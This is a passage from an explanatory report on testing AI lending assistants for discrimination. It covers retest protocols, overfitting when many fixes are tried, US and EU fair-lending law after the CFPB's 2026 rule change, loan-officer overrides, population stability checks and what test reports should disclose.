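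Upstart accepted most of the monitor's advice, including the 0.90 threshold and a rule against alternatives that create new disparities for other groups, but they disagreed about how to judge whether an alternative is accurate enough. In an invented example, the current model has an AUC of 0.720, with an uncertainty interval from 0.710 to 0.730, and the alternative has an AUC of 0.714. The monitor would accept the alternative because 0.714 lies inside the interval. Upstart would compare the two models directly on the same loans. If that comparison showed a loss of 0.006, with an interval from 0.003 to 0.009, Upstart would reject the alternative as less accurate.

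Upstart measures the loss better, because testing both models on the same loans cancels much of the noise. The monitor's interval also widens with fewer loans, so worse alternatives would pass a small test. But Upstart's method doesn't show whether a loss of 0.006 matters. With enough data, it could reject an alternative over a difference too small for anyone to notice. Relman Colfax warns that lenders who insist on equal performance may rarely adopt a less discriminatory model. The monitor reported that its own alternative was essentially indistinguishable from Upstart's model at predicting default, although Upstart also needed to predict early repayment. A sensible compromise would be to set the largest acceptable loss in advance and check whether the whole interval for the difference stays below it.

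### Overfitting to the test

The more fixes a lender tries, the less it can trust the best result. Suppose it tests 100 prompts that all have a true approval gap of 3 percentage points, and each measurement has an independent random error of about one point. The lowest measured gap would average about 0.5 points. The lender would choose that prompt, but its gap would average about 3 points when measured on new applicants. Even with only ten prompts, the lowest measured gap would average about 1.5 points.

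If every prompt runs on the same files, the errors are partly shared and the effect is smaller. But a prompt can then succeed because it suits those particular files or names. A fixed sentence like "use no bias" carries less of this risk than a setting chosen from many candidates, as long as the tester didn't try many other sentences first.

One lender in Black and colleagues' interviews limits how often its modellers can check a draft model for bias. The lender does this to stop them from inferring applicants' race through repeated queries, but such a limit also reduces overfitting.

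### A protocol for the retest

The safest approach is to set aside fresh material before anyone starts on a fix:

1. Divide the base applications into a development set and a final set. Divide the names, neighbourhoods and other signals in the same way, so that the final test uses new signals as well as new files.
2. Develop the fix on the first set and record every version tried.
3. Choose one version. Write down the groups, outcomes and largest acceptable gaps before opening the final set.
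4. Run the old and new versions on the final set with the lender's real settings, including any redaction software.
5. Compare approvals, interest rates, refusals and stated reasons. Check other protected groups too, since a fix for one can harm another.
6. Check that the assistant can still judge credit. Raising the debt-to-income ratio should still lower the approval rate, and predictions of default should be about as accurate as before.
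7. Use an equivalence test to decide whether the remaining gaps are small enough.

If the new version fails, the lender can study the final set to find out why, but it then needs new files and signals for the next attempt.

The equivalence test needs a reasonably large sample. Suppose the lender will accept an approval gap of up to 2 percentage points, and swapping the signal changes 5.8% of decisions, as it did for GPT-3.5 Turbo in the hiring audit. If the fix has removed the gap, about 1,200 pairs give an 80% chance of passing. If a gap of one point remains, the lender needs about 3,600 pairs for the same chance.

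A passing result also stays valid for only a limited time when the lender rents its model. GPT-4 Turbo's approval gap grew within three months without any change to the prompt, and a fix could lose its effect just as quickly. The lender can catch such changes by rerunning a fixed set of pairs every month, as long as nobody uses that set to tune the prompt.

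## What a test result establishes about a lending decision

In the US, the legal meaning of a failed test, even a well-run one, depends on which test the assistant failed and, since July 2026, on the kind of loan. It also depends on who decides on the loan, because a test of the assistant's recommendations may reveal little about actual approvals if a loan officer makes the final decision.

### Which test supports which claim

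A matched-pair test gives the most direct evidence of disparate treatment. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), explains that a lender typically commits disparate treatment if it directly considers a protected trait when evaluating an application. So if the assistant's answers change with the applicant's race as stated in the prompt, the lender has a serious problem even if its approval-rate ratio is 0.95.

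A discrimination claim is harder to make when the signal is a name or a neighbourhood. Under the amended commentary, neutral criteria are unlawful only if they act as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people with a protected trait. Developers don't design general-purpose language models to penalize surnames, and it is unclear whose intention would count. A lender that keeps using a model after learning of such a penalty from a matched-pair test would probably find it harder to deny intent.

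A gap between groups of real applicants belongs to a disparate-impact case, which has three steps. The Regulation B commentary that applied until July, quoted in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, contained the main elements, and the US housing department, HUD (2023), adopted a similar test for housing and mortgages:

1. The person suing identifies a practice and shows that it harms a protected group disproportionately.
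2. The lender shows that the practice meets a legitimate business need.
3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would meet that need.

Suppose an assistant approves 60% of the reference group and 48% of another group. The 12-point gap is evidence for step 1, but the Supreme Court has held that a plaintiff must also connect the gap to a particular policy. One way to do this is to run the same applications through the lender's previous scoring model. If that model produces a 7-point gap, the switch to the assistant added the other 5.

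Repayment records matter most at step 2. If they show that the scores rank borrowers well and are calibrated within each group, the lender has good evidence that the scores serve a business need. This evidence is weaker if the assistant predicts default no better than the model it replaced, because the older model is then an obvious alternative at step 3.

| Test | What a failure supports | What it leaves open |
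|---|---|---|
| Matched pairs | The signal changed the assistant's answer | Intent, if the signal is a proxy, and the gap among real applicants |
| Group comparison | Outcomes differ between groups | The cause and the justification |
| Calibration within groups | The scores misjudge a group's risk | Whether a better model is available |
| Checks on stated reasons | The denial notices may be inaccurate | Whether the decisions were fair |

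A pass is equally specific: passing one of these tests does not mean that the assistant would pass the others.

### Why the CFPB removed disparate impact

Congress passed the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1974 to prohibit discrimination by sex and marital status, and added race, age and other traits in 1976. The Federal Reserve Board, which wrote the first regulations, concluded from congressional committee reports that the Act also covered disparate impact. The CFPB reversed this position in a rule published on 22 April 2026 and in force since 21 July. Regulation B now states that the Act does not provide for the "effects test", the regulation's name for disparate impact.

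The CFPB's main argument is that the credit statute's wording doesn't refer to the consequences of an action. The Supreme Court has allowed disparate-impact claims under laws whose text refers to consequences as well as motive. The employment statute covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" an employee, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home. The credit statute only forbids discriminating "on the basis of" protected traits.

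The CFPB also worries that the threat of disparate-impact liability pushes lenders to balance their results by race, which could violate the Constitution. It adds that this liability may burden AI developers and hold back models that could expand access to credit.

Opponents read the text differently. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, points out that the Supreme Court used the phrase "on the basis of" in the 1971 employment case that established disparate impact. Other critics note that the credit statute requires courts to consider how far a violation was intentional when setting punitive damages, which suggests that some violations are unintentional. The bureau replies that this wording could refer to different degrees of intent.

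The hardest precedent for the CFPB is probably the Supreme Court's 2015 decision to allow disparate-impact claims under the part of the Fair Housing Act that covers mortgage lending. Like the credit statute, that part forbids lenders to "discriminate" without mentioning consequences. The CFPB answers that neighbouring provisions of the Act mention consequences, or make sense only if disparate impact is unlawful, and that the credit statute has no such provisions. The distinction is reasonable, but a court could easily reject it.

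Courts don't have to defer to the CFPB's reading of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. By the CFPB's count, two federal appeals courts have found, with little analysis of the text, that the act allows disparate-impact claims, and two have assumed so without deciding.

The policy dispute bears on language models. The proposal drew roughly 64,500 comments, many of them from opponents. Some opponents argued that disparate-impact liability matters most for automated models because intent is hard to prove. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) expects lenders to experiment more with automated underwriting under the new rule, and accepts that some consumers may be more likely to be refused credit or pay higher prices. GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026), a review by Congress's audit office, notes that the CFPB lacked the data to quantify the savings it expects for lenders.

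The CFPB left open two questions that matter to testers. Lenders asked it to confirm that they may still estimate applicants' demographics to check their own compliance, but it declined, saying that such guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. Others asked it to state that statistical imbalances alone can't prove disparate treatment, and it left that question to the courts.

### The lawsuits and the other agencies

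Two nonprofits and two consultancies sued the CFPB in Washington on 27 May. The National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) names SolasAI and BLDS, which advise lenders on fair lending, among the plaintiffs. Both firms have a commercial interest in the old rule. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) reports that they cite this interest openly, arguing that the bureau ignored the time and money such firms had spent on disparate-impact programs. They also object that lenders will need separate compliance rules for mortgages and other loans.

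According to Orrick's *Fair lending groups sue CFPB over Reg B final rule* (2026), the complaint alleges that the rule is arbitrary, exceeds the bureau's authority and is invalid because of how the acting director was appointed. The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. The legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor later reported that both sides had agreed to seek summary judgment, a ruling without a trial.

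Rouzer (2026) announced in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* that the National Urban League and a Massachusetts community development association filed a second suit in Boston's federal court district on 29 October. The suit challenges the same removal of disparate impact and the rule's changes on discouraging applicants and on credit programs for disadvantaged groups.

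Other federal agencies have moved in the same direction as the CFPB. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the credit statute against many nonbank lenders, stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims in August, according to Berry's *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact* (2026). The regulator of national banks had already removed disparate impact from its guidance, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

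### What survives

The same gap now has different legal consequences for different loans:

| Loan | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact |
|---|---|---|
| Mortgage or home-equity loan | Credit statute and Fair Housing Act | Fair Housing Act and some state laws |
| Credit card, car loan or personal loan | Credit statute | Some state laws, and federal law only if a court rejects the CFPB's reading |

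HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its disparate-impact regulation. NCLC's *Comments To HUD on DI Proposal* (2026) argues that repeal would make it easier for lenders to evade the law. But the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act itself allows disparate-impact claims, so mortgage applicants could still bring them without the regulation.

The Fair Housing Act does not cover age or marital status, so a mortgage lender whose assistant disadvantages older applicants faces claims mainly under the credit statute and state law. Regulation B allows a scoring system to use age as a predictor only if the system is statistically sound and doesn't count old age against the applicant. Any other system is "judgmental" and may consider age only to assess a relevant element of creditworthiness. A language model not fitted to repayment records would probably count as judgmental. A lender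 whose files state applicants' ages should therefore run matched pairs on age as well as race and sex.

State law now matters more. NCLC lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong statutes. It also reports that New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that disparate impact may violate state law. Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its fair housing law in May 2026.

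Massachusetts has applied these laws to an underwriting model. In July 2025 its attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with the student-loan company Earnest. The attorney general alleged that Earnest's model put Black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage by using the average default rate at an applicant's college, and that the company had not tested the model for disparate impact. Because the case settled, no court ruled on the allegations. A matched-pair test that changed only the names would have missed the alleged problem, since both applications in a pair would list the same college.

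### The EU's AI Act and a New York testing list

The EU's AI Act classifies AI that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, unless its purpose is to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, document how the system works, design it so that people can oversee it, and monitor it after sale. Lenders must also consider how such a system could affect fundamental rights before they start using it. The Act sets no maximum gap between groups, so a European lender still has to choose and defend its own margin.

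These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so a lender should confirm when they apply.

New York's Department of Financial Services gives more specific advice on statistics in its 2024 circular on AI, although the circular covers insurance, not loans. The department suggests several measures that also suit credit, including the approval-rate ratio, the odds of denial, standardized mean differences and significance tests. Insurers that find a disparity should look for a legitimate explanation and then for a less discriminatory alternative, much as in the three legal steps. A lender could adopt the same sequence for an assistant before a regulator requires it.

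### From a recommendation to a decision

When a loan officer makes the final decision, the approval rate depends on the assistant's recommendations and on how often the officer overrides them:

approval rate = a × (1 − d) + (1 − a) × u

Here a is the share of applicants the assistant recommends approving, d is the share of those whom officers deny anyway, and u is the share of recommended denials that officers approve. In this example, the assistant treats the groups equally but the officers don't:

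| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant recommends approval (a) | 70% | 70% |
| Officers deny these applicants anyway (d) | 5% | 5% |
| Officers approve recommended denials (u) | 30% | 10% |
| **Final approval rate** | **75.5%** | **69.5%** |

Officers approved applicants whom the assistant had recommended denying three times as often in group A as in group B, which created a six-point gap in final approval rates. Officers can also hide a gap in the assistant's recommendations. If the assistant recommended approving 69% of group A and 60% of group B, and officers approved 10% of the recommended denials in group A and 31% in group B, both groups would have a final approval rate of about 72%. A tester who looked only at final decisions would miss the assistant's bias, which would reappear if the lender later automated the decision.

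According to the CFPB's commentary, scoring systems generally avoid disparate treatment, but it could occur when a lender combines a score with individual discretion.

Studies of risk scores in criminal justice suggest that people respond to advice differently depending on the defendant's race. In *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019), online workers predicted defendants' behaviour. Those who saw a risk score still predicted less accurately than the score alone, and seeing it raised their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants. *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019) included a lending task and found that people judged the model's accuracy poorly. *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (Albright, 2019) examined real bail decisions in Kentucky and found that judges overrode lenient recommendations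 more often for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar risk.

Mortgage data suggest the problem may be smaller in lending. Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo examined applications for which lenders had recommendations from automated systems that did not consider race. After accounting for observable risk, they found that lenders denied minority applicants 1 to 2 percentage points more often, partly because of risk factors the researchers couldn't observe directly. But these loan officers used conventional underwriting software. A language model's fluent explanation could lead officers to follow bad advice more often, or give them reasons to question it, and there is little evidence on which effect is stronger.

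A lender can find out by running an experiment on its own officers. An officer would notice two identical files with different names, so the lender has to give each version to a different officer, chosen at random. Half of the files should come with the assistant's recommendation and half without it. The effect of the advice on the racial gap is then:

effect = (gap with advice) − (gap without advice)

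If approval rates are around 80%, detecting a five-point effect takes about 2,100 files in each of the four combinations of name and advice, or roughly 8,400 in all. Few lenders could run that many reviews, so most could detect only a larger effect. Lenders can at least record every recommendation, decision and override, with the officer's reason, and compare override rates by group among applicants with similar files.

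### Who applies in the first place

All these measures leave out people who never apply. Suppose two groups each contain 10,000 equally creditworthy households that want a loan, but 1,000 apply from group A and 400 from group B. If the lender approves 70% of the applicants from each group, the approval-rate ratio is 1.00, but group A gets 700 loans and group B gets 280.

The ratio of approval rates can also fall when a lender makes more loans to a group. If outreach brings in another 200 applicants from group B, with weaker finances, and the lender approves 40% of them, the group's approval rate drops from 70% to 60%. The ratio falls to 0.86 even though 80 more people in the group got loans. The tester should therefore report the number of applications and loans along with the rates, and compare the applicants with the population the lender serves.

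Language models can influence who applies for credit if lenders use them to write advertisements or answer questions from potential applicants. The rule narrowed Regulation B's ban on discouraging applicants. The ban now covers words and images that the lender knows, or should know, would lead a reasonable person to expect a refusal or worse terms because of a protected trait. Cooley explains that decisions about where to advertise or open branches do not count as discouragement on their own, although the Fair Housing Act and state laws may still apply to them.

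The CFPB's examples of unlawful statements include telling an applicant who mentions being retired not to bother applying. A chatbot could easily say something similar. A tester can check by asking the same question as a retired person and as a worker with the same income, then comparing how often the chatbot encourages each to apply. The tester should also read a sample of the answers, since a discouraging tone can be hard to count.

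### When the model or the applicants change

Under Regulation B's commentary, a lender that uses age in a scoring system must revalidate the system often enough to keep it statistically sound. If the system comes from outside, the lender is still responsible for validating it on its own data. The same principle makes sense for any language model from a vendor. The lender should ask the vendor for a fixed version and advance notice of its retirement, and test the replacement as a new assistant.

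The CFPB's commentary suggests two checks: comparing delinquency rates across score bands, and looking for changes in the applicant population. A common measure for the second is the population stability index (PSI):

PSI = Σ (share now − share before) × ln(share now / share before)

The sum runs over the score bands. Analysts often treat a value below 0.1 as stable and one above 0.25 as a major change. The index can miss a change in a small group if the lender calculates it only for everyone together. In this example, the group makes up 10% of applicants and nobody else's scores have changed:

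| Score band | Group, before | Group, now | Everyone, before | Everyone, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 20% | 50% | 47% |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| High risk | 20% | 50% | 20% | 23% |
| **PSI** | | **0.55** | | **0.006** |

The overall figure looks excellent, although half of the group is now in the high-risk band. To find out why so many are in that band, the lender can rerun a fixed set of old applications. If their scores have moved, the model or its software has changed. If they haven't, the new applicants probably differ from earlier ones, perhaps because of a new advertising campaign or a local factory closure.

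Monthly checks will produce some false alarms, so the lender could use a stricter cut-off or repeat any significant result on fresh files before acting. It should also decide in advance how large a gap would lead it to suspend the assistant, because that decision is harder to make fairly once the assistant is in daily use.

Repayment data arrive too slowly to give early warning. If the lender defines default as failure within two years, it can't fully check the calibration of this month's loans until the end of 2028. Until then, it has to rely on matched pairs, approval rates, override rates and early missed payments.

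### What a test report should disclose

Lenders have some legal reasons to keep test results private. Regulation B protects the results of certain voluntary self-tests from use by government agencies and applicants, provided the lender corrects any likely violations. The protection applies to tests that create new information, which probably includes matched pairs, but not to analyses of existing loan files. Even a private report should contain enough detail for someone else to repeat the test:

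- **The assistant:** the model's exact version, the dates of the test, the full prompt, the settings, any redaction software and the approval threshold.
- **The files:** where they came from, how many there were and how the tester chose them.
- **The groups:** which signals the tester used, or how the tester inferred group membership, and which groups were too small to test.
- **The outcomes:** approvals, interest rates, refusals to answer and stated reasons, with the raw rates for each group and any answers the tester excluded.
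- **The uncertainty:** confidence intervals, detection floors, the acceptable margin and the date the lender chose it, and the number of comparisons.
- **The history:** every prompt or model the lender tried before the final version, and whether the final test used fresh files.
- **Repayment:** how many applicants have no known outcome and what the tester assumed about them.
- **The decision:** who makes it, how often officers override the assistant in each group, and whether the test included them.
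- **The tester:** who ran the test, who paid for it and whether the lender could veto publication.

The main finding should cover only what the lender tested. For example, a lender might report: "On 1,200 pairs drawn from our 2026 car-loan applications, the assistant recommended approval 0.4 percentage points less often for Black names than for white names. The 90% interval runs from 0.7 points in favour of Black names to 1.5 points against them, which is within the 2-point margin we set before testing. We did not test interest rates or our loan officers' final decisions."
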